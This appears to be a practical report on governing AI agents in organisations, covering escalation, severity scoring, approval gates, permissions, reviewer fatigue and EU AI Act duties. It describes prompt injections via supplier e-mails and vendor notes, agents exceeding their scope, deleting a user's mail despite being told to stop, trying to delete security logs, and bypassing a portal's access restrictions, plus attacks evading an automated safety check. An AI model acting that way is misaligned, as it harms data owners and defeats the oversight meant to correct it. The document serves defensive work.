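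In the survey that produced the larger figure, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47 per cent). Business software with built-in automation and developers' own workflows followed at 40 per cent each. Agents leave different traces in each of these places. An identity administrator can list every service account and token and ask who uses each one. Network logs show which machines connect to model suppliers, and expense claims show who pays for a model privately. Administrators of mail and sales software can list the outside applications that staff have connected. Agents on laptops are harder to see. Microsoft's *AI and agents* page announces preview features for discovering unregistered agents, including local ones such as OpenClaw and Claude Code.

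When a search finds an unregistered agent, its builder could have ten working days to register it before the SOC revokes its tokens. Switching off every such agent immediately would disrupt useful work and encourage staff to hide the next one. However, an agent that can move money or write to outsiders should be paused in the meantime.

### Dividing the work

Organisations often use a responsibility matrix to divide incident work. Each task has one person who does the work, one who has the final say, some who give advice beforehand and some who are told about it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives an example in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The incident commander, who leads the response, has the final say on declaring an incident, taking a model offline and the closing review, while AI engineers do the work. The engineers both carry out the technical investigation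 and have the final say on it. Legal and compliance staff have the final say on what the organisation tells outsiders, and communications staff write it.

CoSAI invites readers to tailor the matrix, and it needs some changes for agents. It has no column for the SOC, the agent owner, the supplier or executives, and no row for restarting. It would also make the engineers who configured an agent accountable for investigating their own work. Legal staff give advice before anyone takes a model offline, which could delay the shutdown at night or on weekends. An adapted version might look as follows.

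| Task | Does the work | Has the final say | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory entry current | Engineers | Agent owner | SOC sees every change |
| Grade an alert | SOC analyst | Incident commander | Owner explains what the agent should be doing |
| Stop the agent | SOC analyst, engineer or owner | Whoever is first on the scene, then the incident commander | Legal staff hear afterwards |
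| Investigate | Incident response team, with engineers | Incident commander | Supplier provides logs and knowledge of the model |
| Allow a restart | Engineers | Owner and incident commander together | An executive also signs after a serious incident |
| Shut down a critical business service | IT staff | Executive on call | Incident commander recommends |
| Tell outsiders | Communications staff | Legal staff | Incident commander checks the facts |

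The agent owner should come from the part of the business that uses the agent. Engineers can explain how an invoice agent works, but only someone in accounts can say whether sending suppliers forty messages on the last day of the month is normal.

When a company rents its model, CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training and the security of the hosting. The customer is responsible for prompts, filtering in its own application, compliance and incident detection, so it usually can't rely on the provider to notice a misbehaving agent. Official guidance has not settled this boundary, and NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among its future work, so for now the contract has to define it. The contract should name an emergency contact who answers at weekends and state how long the provider keeps logs and how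 fast it hands them over. It should also arrange access for incident responders whose requests the provider's safety filters would otherwise block, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Authority to stop and authority to restart

The analyst on duty should be able to stop most agents without asking anyone, because an unnecessary pause usually costs much less than a missed incident. Suppose pausing the invoice agent for two hours costs £500 in clerks' time, and leaving it running through a real incident would cost £50,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 per cent (£500 divided by £50,000). Few alerts that reach a person are less likely than that to be real.

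The calculation gives a different answer for an agent that routes deliveries for a warehouse. If a pause there costs £20,000 and a real incident would again cost £50,000, the analyst needs to be at least 40 per cent sure that the incident is real before pausing the agent. These figures are guesses, and they are hard to make well in the middle of the night, so the owner should make them beforehand and mark the inventory entry either "stop" or "call first". Saul recommends a similar exercise, a containment decision tree that starts from what the team can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. A "call first" entry should also name a lesser measure that the analyst may take immediately, such as freezing new routes while lorries already on the road finish their rounds.

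A person usually has to make this decision, because few organisations have automated it. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11 per cent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's 418-person survey block the action automatically, while 38 per cent require human approval and 24 per cent require only a log entry. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets the response to defined scenarios in advance, and software to enforce it. The same policy can let ordinary users stop an agent, since a clerk who sees the invoice agent writing to a stranger is closer to the problem than anyone in the SOC.

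Restarting an agent, unlike stopping it, should require signatures from both the agent owner and the incident commander. A mistaken stop wastes a few hours, but a mistaken restart can begin the incident again, as OpenAI found on 8 July. The owner knows what harm the delay is doing and will want the agent back, while the commander knows what the investigation has not yet explained, so neither should decide alone. CoSAI also wants leadership to approve the key stages of recovery. The owner should not be able to overrule a stop while the commander's team is still working.

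### A scale for severity

A severity level determines who gets called and how quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to score control incidents and near-misses. They suggest that severity depends on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave the scores to future work, so each organisation has to write its own scale until then.

The United States government already scores ordinary cyber incidents by points. The NCCIC, a federal cyber security centre, offers a public version of one federal scoring tool, the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, in which the user picks an option in each category and the total updates. The NCCIC recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs. It also warns that any category left at its default counts as zero, so an incomplete score is too low. This is a problem in the first minutes of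 an agent incident, when most of the answers are missing.

The scale below is an illustration. It gives up to three points for each of five factors.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | No harm | Minor cost or nuisance | Confidential data exposed, or an important service down | Danger to people, or a threat to the organisation's survival |
| Reach | Only the agent's own task | One team or system | Several teams or systems | People or systems outside |
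| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Staff can undo it in hours | Days of work, or only a partial repair | Permanent |
| Speed | Agent stopped | Harm could grow over days | Over hours | Within minutes |
| Oversight | Intact | A control failed by accident | The agent got round a limit | The agent disabled, deceived or evaded the people or tools watching it |

A total score of 0 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 moderate, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 15 critical. An unknown factor scores 2 until someone can assess it. A score of 3 for impact or oversight makes the incident at least high, whatever the total. For a near-miss, the analyst scores impact, reach, reversibility and oversight as if the last barrier had failed, but scores speed as observed.

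Oversight is a separate factor because an agent that has weakened monitoring makes every other score less reliable. If it has deleted logs, for example, the score for reach may be low only because nobody can see how far it went.

The following three incidents are invented. In the first, a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes the invoice agent forward four invoices a minute to an outside address, and the agent is still forwarding them when the alert arrives. In the second, a coding agent deletes 3,000 files from its own team's project. A backup will restore them by lunchtime, but the agent is still running with the same access. In the third, a maintenance agent instructed to free up space on a server each night tries to delete the security logs, which are the largest files there. It fails only because a backup program happens to have locked them. Most but not all of the logs have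 copies.

| Incident | Impact | Reach | Reversibility | Speed | Oversight | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded invoices | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Deleted project files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Moderate |
| Attempt on the logs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | High, by the oversight rule |

Pausing the coding agent takes its speed score to 0 and its total to 3, so the incident becomes low severity and the owner can deal with it in working hours. Pausing the invoice agent lowers its total to 8, which is moderate, but the stolen invoices are still outside the organization. The incident commander should therefore decide when to lower a severity level, rather than let it drop automatically with the score.

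The near-miss harmed nobody, but it has the same severity level as the leak because nobody yet knows whether the agent succeeded on an earlier night. If it did, the evidence would be gone. Some owners will find this level excessive, since the agent was only trying to free up space. ASD's ACSC describes a related case in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. Only the insider's case is an attack, but both get the same score, so responders can start before they know the cause.

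In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft observes that a model giving wrong medical information is more serious than the same model getting trivia wrong, and concludes that a severity framework should guide judgement without replacing it. A team can test its severity scale by scoring its last ten incidents and checking whether the levels match how urgently people now think they should have acted. It should also decide who settles disagreements about severity. In a second CoSAI matrix, SOC staff work out the severity written into a response plan and product managers have the final say. Product managers know what an interruption costs, but they also have a motive to grade their own products' incidents low. Once an incident is under way, the incident commander is better placed to have the final say.

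### One escalation path

An escalation path needs times, deputies and a rule for silence. The example below is for a high incident at any hour.

| Time since the alert | Person | Action | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | SOC analyst on duty | Grades the alert, stops the agent if its entry is marked "stop", and calls the agent owner and incident commander together | At 5 minutes the alert goes to a second analyst |
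| By 5 minutes | Agent owner | Explains whether the behaviour is expected | Analyst calls the owner's deputy |
| By 10 minutes | Owner's deputy | Does the same, with the same authority | Analyst stops the agent, even if its entry is marked "call first" |
| By 15 minutes | Incident commander | Takes charge and confirms the level | Deputy commander takes charge |
| By 30 minutes | Executive on call, legal staff, supplier's emergency contact | Hear what has happened and what the commander needs from them | The response carries on without them |

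For a critical incident, the analyst calls the executive and the commander at the same time. A moderate incident goes to the owner within four working hours, and a low-severity one waits for the weekly review.

Under this path, if nobody answers, the analyst may stop an agent but may not let it continue or restart. If the analyst instead had to try the owner, the deputy, a department head and an executive in turn, waiting 15 minutes for each, an hour could pass without a decision. An agent leaking four invoices a minute would send 240 in that time, compared with 40 under the ten-minute rule. If its entry were marked "stop" and the analyst acted within five minutes, it would send at most 20. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit, which was designed for a company's own tests, it would send 120.

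Deputies need the same access and authority as the people they replace, including the ability to log in to the console, and must take their holidays at different times from them. Long incidents also require deputies because tired responders make mistakes, and Microsoft advises managers to schedule breaks and structured handovers.

### How escalation paths fail

An escalation path can fail if the first sign of trouble looks like an ordinary fault. Suppose the invoice agent slows the payments ledger by copying all of it. Database engineers see a heavy load, add capacity and close the ticket, and the SOC never hears about it. To prevent this, every outage ticket can include the question of whether an agent has access to the affected system, which staff can answer from the inventory. If the answer is yes, the SOC gets a copy of the ticket. Microsoft also warns that if a ticketing system has no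 category for a new kind of harm, staff will file it under "other" and the pattern will go unnoticed.

Ownership disputes also cause delay. Goli suggests that the identity team might own an agent's identity, a risk owner its authorisation, the platform team its enforcement while running, and security operations its records. This divides expertise sensibly, but during an incident each of the four can reasonably believe that another is in charge. The dispute gets worse when the person who built the agent has left the company. It helps if, by default, the team that receives the alert keeps it until another team accepts it by name, and the SOC temporarily owns any agent without an owner. Microsoft notes that the person in command need not be the best technical expert, as long as everyone knows who is in command.

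Staff also delay escalation because they want to be sure. An analyst may watch an odd pattern for another twenty minutes, and feel careful doing so, to avoid the embarrassment of waking an executive over a false alarm. Microsoft argues that managers should make it safe to raise a flag early, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. That is right about any single call, but an owner woken by false alarms three nights a week will eventually mute the phone, so someone has to count the false alarms and improve the alerts behind them. Staff may never be certain of the cause, because an agent's behaviour can come from its training, its instructions and what it has just read all at once. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew the activity was real and still did not stop the test. Each severity level should therefore specify an action, such as pausing the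 agent, as well as the people to tell.

Finally, an escalation path may stall when it reaches another organisation. A team that opens an ordinary support ticket with its model supplier on a Saturday may not hear back until Monday. The commander needs the supplier's emergency number and the account details somewhere that does not depend on the affected systems, and someone should ring the number every few months to check who answers. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report control incidents, since the victim of an agent may notice an incident before the agent's operator does. Delays between organisations can be very long. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got round the access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June, while researching government spending on medicines, and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned,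 received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

### A separate AI incident team or an extended one

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. They argue that an AI system is still software on a network, open to many of the usual threats, and that the distinction between AI risks and other risks is disappearing as businesses use AI throughout their operations. Having one team also helps in the first minutes of an incident, when its nature is uncertain, because with two teams someone would have to decide which was responsible before either could respond.

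Staffing is another reason to use a single team. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, and at least five allowing for holidays and sick leave. An organisation with a dozen agents will not hire five people solely to handle agent incidents.

The argument for a separate team is that some AI incidents are not about security. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an older article from an association of privacy professionals, includes discrimination and physical safety among the ways AI fails, and proposes that a risk officer, an ethics board or a governance committee could oversee the plan. A SOC has little experience of deciding whether an agent has treated loan applicants unfairly. Raunak and Cihon likewise proposed separate streams of work at NIST for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction. Even for attacks, Saul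 says in the abstract for his workshop talk (NIST, 2026) that the traditional incident response phases are proven but that each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. ASD's ACSC concedes that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

These arguments support adding different expertise more than creating a second team. CoSAI's proposed response team includes AI engineers, data scientists and business staff alongside security analysts, lawyers and communications specialists. Most organisations can get the same result by keeping one alert queue and one incident commander, and adding two or three people who understand the agents to the on-call list. A company that trains its own models or runs thousands of agents has enough incidents to justify full-time specialists. They should still receive their alerts through the same queue, because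 a second team could easily recreate the gap at OpenAI between the people who knew about the message boards and the people who repaired the server.

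## Deciding which agent actions need a person's approval

Unlike an escalation path, which is used after something has gone wrong, an approval gate can stop a harmful action before it happens, provided that someone has decided which actions need approval. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), too many approval prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few leave an agent free to do irreversible damage.

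### Sorting actions into four treatments

An organisation can forbid an action, make it wait for approval, allow it while someone watches, or allow it and check a sample later. The choice depends on reversibility, impact and exposure to untrusted content.

Reversibility means whether, and how quickly, staff can correct a mistake. A backup counts only if someone has tested restoring from it. Impact means the worst plausible result, which may be much worse than the usual one. For example, a tool that normally sends receipts could also send the customer list. Exposure means that the agent has read something an outsider could have written, during the task or in its stored notes. In *Don't Anoint the Agents*, Trent (2026) warns about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world, because a single poisoned document may be enough to make such an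 agent act against its owner.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a prompt injection with much confidence, but engineers can check whether an agent has read outside content and use that as a practical substitute for likelihood. The rules below are one way to combine the three factors.

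| If the action goes wrong | Agent has read only trusted content | Agent has read outsiders' content |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, and staff can put it right within hours | Allow, sample later | Allow and watch |
| Serious harm, but staff can put it right within hours | Allow and watch | Approve first |
| Little harm, but permanent | Allow and watch | Approve first |
| Serious and permanent harm | Approve first | Forbid |

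Actions that only read the organisation's own data can stay in the sampled class even after exposure, because a hijacked agent does its damage through a later action, which is classified separately. This reasoning doesn't apply to fetching a web page, because an agent can leak data by putting it in the address it requests.

For the invoice agent, which reads suppliers' e-mails all day, the rules give these results.

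| Action | Reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search supplier mail, read the ledger | Reads only the company's own records | Allow, sample weekly |
| Reply to a known supplier in a fixed form of words | A second message can correct a mistake | Allow and watch |
| Write to an address the company has never used | Nobody can recall the message, but it covers only one invoice | Approve first |
| Send a batch of invoices outside | A leak would be serious and permanent | Forbid |
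| Change the ledger or open payroll | Outside the agent's purpose | Forbid |

A person may still take an action that the agent is forbidden to take. If the agent may not send invoices and an auditor needs a batch, a clerk sends them by hand, working from the original request rather than the agent's summary of it.

The rules also need limits on totals, because an agent that leaks invoices one at a time would not trigger a rule about batches. The owner might allow three approved messages a day to new addresses and have the software pause the agent at the fourth.

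### Enforcing the rules with permissions

Written instructions to an agent do not enforce anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Software between the agent and its tools has to apply the rules instead. In the *Two-Dimensional Framework*, this software first blocks actions listed as forbidden, then allows those listed as safe, and sends everything else to a person. Yan built software of this kind that applies the strictest rule when several match, and sends a request to a person when no rule matches or it can't classify the tool with confidence.

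Yan used a language model to classify tools from their descriptions. In a simulation of rules that banned whole categories of action, the model's classifications let through 14 per cent of the tools that should have been stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. An organisation whose agent has a dozen tools should therefore classify them by hand.

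The safest way to forbid an action is to give the agent no means of doing it, which is the principle of least privilege. The invoice agent's ledger token can be read-only, and its mail token can open only the supplier mailbox. The agent does not need to hold permissions in advance for actions that require approval. When the clerk approves a message to a new address, the software can issue a token that works for that one message and expires after five minutes.

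Broad permissions easily undo this work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the coding agent's active command-line users had pre-approved programs such as Python, which can run almost any instruction. Trent adds that an agent with narrow access can still do great harm if it is allowed to chain tools together or keep going after a failed step. He argues for "least agency", which limits both what an agent can reach and how far it may go without asking. For the invoice agent, that could mean stopping after 20 tool calls on one question.

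### The May 2026 guidance from six national agencies

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It groups the risks of agents into five classes.

| Class | How the risk arises | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on and uses a support agent's old authorisation to reach customer accounts |
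| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker steers it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | A planning fault floods the system with repeated tasks, and other agents accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what made a decision | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one caused an error |

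An approval gate helps most with an agent's behaviour and does little about a shared token or a missing log, so the agencies also call for controls on privileges and identity. Each agent should have only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it, and should not be able to change its own privileges. Each should also have its own cryptographic identity, recorded in a register that staff regularly compare with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register.

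The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. They list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as points where a person should check. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait in quarantine until a person reviews it. The agencies also want ways to reverse an agent's actions and to return the agent to an earlier version known to behave well.

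For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, with a human added only when the stakes are high. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned e-mail may all make the same mistake, and most of the long-standing message-board users at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of objecting to it. Approval by several agents is more reliable if they use different models and the checking agent never sees the untrusted text.

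The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have few actions that needed a person's approval. But much of the document concerns high-impact actions, which suggests that the agencies do not expect everyone to follow this advice.

Organisations can start with strict rules and relax them as they learn how an agent behaves, which the agencies call graduated autonomy. If an owner stops requiring approval for an action after 200 requests without a mistake, the agent's error rate on that action could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (3 divided by 200, at 95 per cent confidence). It could be higher still if the reviewers missed mistakes.

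### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval request can look harmless when the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows what the file contains and what the user originally asked for can see that the request should be refused.

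Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but gave the combined effect in one statement with links to the evidence.

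| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The extra benefit of stating the effect is uncertain, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval running from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of the fuller versions led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be alert than office staff, who may see one in a thousand. Even so, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests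 with the best display.

For the invoice agent, a good approval screen would show the clerk's original question word for word, the exact message and recipient, and which records the attachment contains. It would also show that the company has never written to the recipient's address and that the address came from an e-mail received that morning. The software should take all this from its own records, because an agent that has been tricked will give a misleading explanation. Approval should cover only the exact action shown, so any change to the recipient or attachment requires new approval.

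Security teams also need a rule for actions with missing evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the software reports "unknown" when it cannot trace where a file came from, and the strict setting blocks the action. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent). A reviewer who relied on its summary would probably have missed the other 13.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script shows one short command but not the instructions inside the script.

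### When nobody answers

An unanswered request should count as a refusal. The agencies similarly recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. The invoice agent's request might go to the clerk for 30 minutes and then to the senior clerk for another 30. The agent can do other work while it waits. If neither clerk answers, the request lapses and the agent reports that it did not send the message.

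The software should prevent the agent from retrying a refused or lapsed request in different words or through a different tool. A run of such requests may mean that the agent is stuck or that someone has hijacked it, so three in a row could alert the SOC. The agencies advise prioritizing reviews of actions that people have denied.

A late approval can also cause harm, because the facts may have changed. If the clerk paid the supplier by hand while the agent waited, an approval two hours later would trigger a second payment. Approvals therefore need an expiry time, and the software should recheck the facts before acting.

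Waiting for approval is sometimes dangerous. If nobody approves a new route for the warehouse agent, the software can apply the lesser measure already named in the inventory entry instead of letting the agent choose. Where possible, owners should schedule work that needs approval during reviewers' working hours.

### How many requests people can review

Suppose an organisation runs 200 agents, and each makes 30 requests a day that need a person's approval. At two minutes each, the 6,000 requests take 200 hours to review, which is a full working day for 25 people. If the organisation requires approval for only the riskiest 3 per cent, the remaining 180 take six hours.

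The two-minute figure is an assumption. At the 33-second median for Hossain and colleagues' best display, reviewing all 6,000 would still take about 55 hours, or about eight hours each for seven people.

Six hours of review is better shared among several people than given to one. If 180 requests arrive at random over an eight-hour day, a single reviewer is busy three quarters of the time, and each request waits about three minutes on average before it is opened. No requests are reviewed while that person is at lunch. The reviewer would also be making 180 similar decisions in a row. Four people could take 45 requests each, or about an hour and a half of review, and spend the rest of the day on other work.

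The saving also depends on how well the rules identify risky requests. If six of the 6,000 requests are harmful and the 3 per cent that the rules flag for review include only five of them, nobody reviews the sixth. Someone should therefore review a sample of the requests that don't need approval to find out what the rules miss.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who approve many requests pay less attention to each one, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments from 2026 suggest that both are serious problems when people oversee agents.

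Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both approvals would have let 110 dangerous commands through instead of 116.

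Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it stood to gain from this result. The testers also had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent within the same study is hard to explain by low stakes alone. The company found that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use.

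Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, a second saw only those a model flagged, and a third wrote its own rules in advance.

| Group | Actions beyond the task blocked | Prompts per person |
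|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Saw actions flagged by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

In the second group, the model flagged all seven unwanted actions for every participant, so any that went ahead did so because a person approved them. The third group did worst partly because participants set 81 per cent of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when asked. Some approvals were probably deliberate. In the first group, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the third group, which makes its comparison with the others less reliable. All three groups felt highly in control, so people may not notice when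 their oversight is failing.

A security team could make the same mistake as Yan's third group by marking every difficult action "approve first". This looks cautious but leaves the decision to a tired reviewer. The team should forbid any action it already knows is unacceptable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with time because overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires. A clerk who stops writing to suppliers, for example, gradually forgets what a normal message looks like. Their position paper draws on other research, including a 1983 account of how automation leaves operators least prepared when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their practical skills and adding steps that deliberately slow them down at important points. The clerk could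 answer a few suppliers by hand each week and type the name of a new recipient before approving a message. An organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that cannot run.

### Whether human approval can scale

These results are further reason not to rely on approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that businesses will soon deploy thousands of agents. With 5,000 agents instead of 200, requiring approval for 3 per cent of requests would take 150 hours of review a day. To keep review at six hours a day, the organisation could require approval for only about one request in 800.

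Automated checks avoid this limit, and they seem to do better than people on routine commands. However, Anthropic's check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's own experiment. The AI safety company Apollo Research separately designed attacks to get past the check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic strengthened it. An attacker can practise against an automated check thousands of times, and a 7 per cent chance of losing a production database is far too high. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

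The disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions should wait for approval. Nobody needs to approve 6,000 routine requests, but an action that could destroy a company's only copy of its records can wait an hour for someone with time to consider it. It is uncertain how well people would judge such rare requests. Participants in these experiments made many decisions in a short time, so the results may not apply to a reviewer who sees three serious requests a day.

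People may also do better when they review larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern design rather than safety, but they show that users are reading the plans. A reviewer could approve one plan to delete 400 named records instead of answering 400 prompts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan, so software must check each deletion against the approved list and stop the agent if it departs from the list.

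### The security team's own agents

Security teams also use agents to sort and investigate alerts and sometimes respond to them. Trent points out that such an agent can isolate the wrong machine or revoke the wrong person's access. He also says Microsoft's advice for its own security agents is to review the reasoning of preview versions before acting on it, give them no irreversible work and control who can write to their memory.

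These agents are exposed to hostile content almost by definition. An agent that examines a suspicious e-mail may be reading text written by an attacker, who could claim in it that the message is part of an approved test and that the alert can be closed. The following treatments apply under the rules for exposed agents.

| Action by a SOC agent | If it is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close a low-severity alert | An analyst can reopen it | Allow and watch, with a daily sample |
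| Close a high-severity alert | An intruder may stay undetected and do lasting harm | Forbid. The agent recommends and an analyst decides. |
| Isolate one laptop | One person loses an hour's work | Allow and watch, up to five an hour |
| Isolate a payment server | The business stops taking payments until staff reconnect it | Approve first |
| Delete logs | The evidence is gone | Forbid |

Isolating a laptop is an exception to the rule that an unanswered request counts as refused. Waiting may let an intruder spread, and a mistaken isolation is easy to reverse, so the agent isolates the laptop without approval and tells an analyst immediately. The cap of five laptops prevents a malfunctioning or hijacked agent from disconnecting a whole office. The agent should also have no control over the emergency accounts that responders would need to stop it.

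Daily samples have to be large enough to find mistakes. If an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, an analyst who checks 50 has only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that day, and about a 71 per cent chance over five days. Extra samples should come from alerts where a mistake would matter most, such as those involving administrators or other agents. Someone outside the shift that uses the agent should check the samples, because analysts who depend on it to keep their queue short have a reason to trust it.

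### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that answers questions about invoices probably would not.

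The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

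Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action. Its strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following those instructions presents a risk as the Act defines it. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, tell workers before using such a system in the workplace,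 and report serious incidents. Relying on a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day and has no power to stop the agent would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

Under Article 14, providers should help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on agents support that criticism, since how often reviewers approved unsafe actions varied greatly with what they saw and how many prompts they had already answered.

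Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the deployers' duties.

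According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. Organisations therefore cannot yet rely on a finished standard for human oversight. A broader duty on AI literacy already applies to all deployers, though the July amendment softened it. Deployers must now take measures to help staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

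## Monitoring agents and checking that the monitoring works

Even with approval gates, most of an agent's actions run without anyone's permission, so security staff have to notice when one goes wrong. They have little settled guidance for this. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on AI systems already in use, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as nascent. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has a separate table for detection, but NIST released it as a preliminary draft for comment. For now, a security team has to choose its own records and alerts and check for itself whether they work.

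### What to record at each step

An ordinary application log might show that the invoice agent's account sent a message at 10:04, but it would not show which question the agent was answering or which e-mail it had just read. Goli recommends one linked record for the whole task, covering tool calls, permission decisions, data the agent used and messages between agents. The entry for the invoice agent's reply to Northgate might look like this.

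| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 48213, step 3, 10:04:12 UTC | What came before and after? |
| Instruction | The clerk's question word for word, and version 7 of the operator's instructions | What was the agent supposed to do? |
| Content read | E-mail 9917 from Northgate, fetched at 10:03:58 | Could outside text have steered it? |
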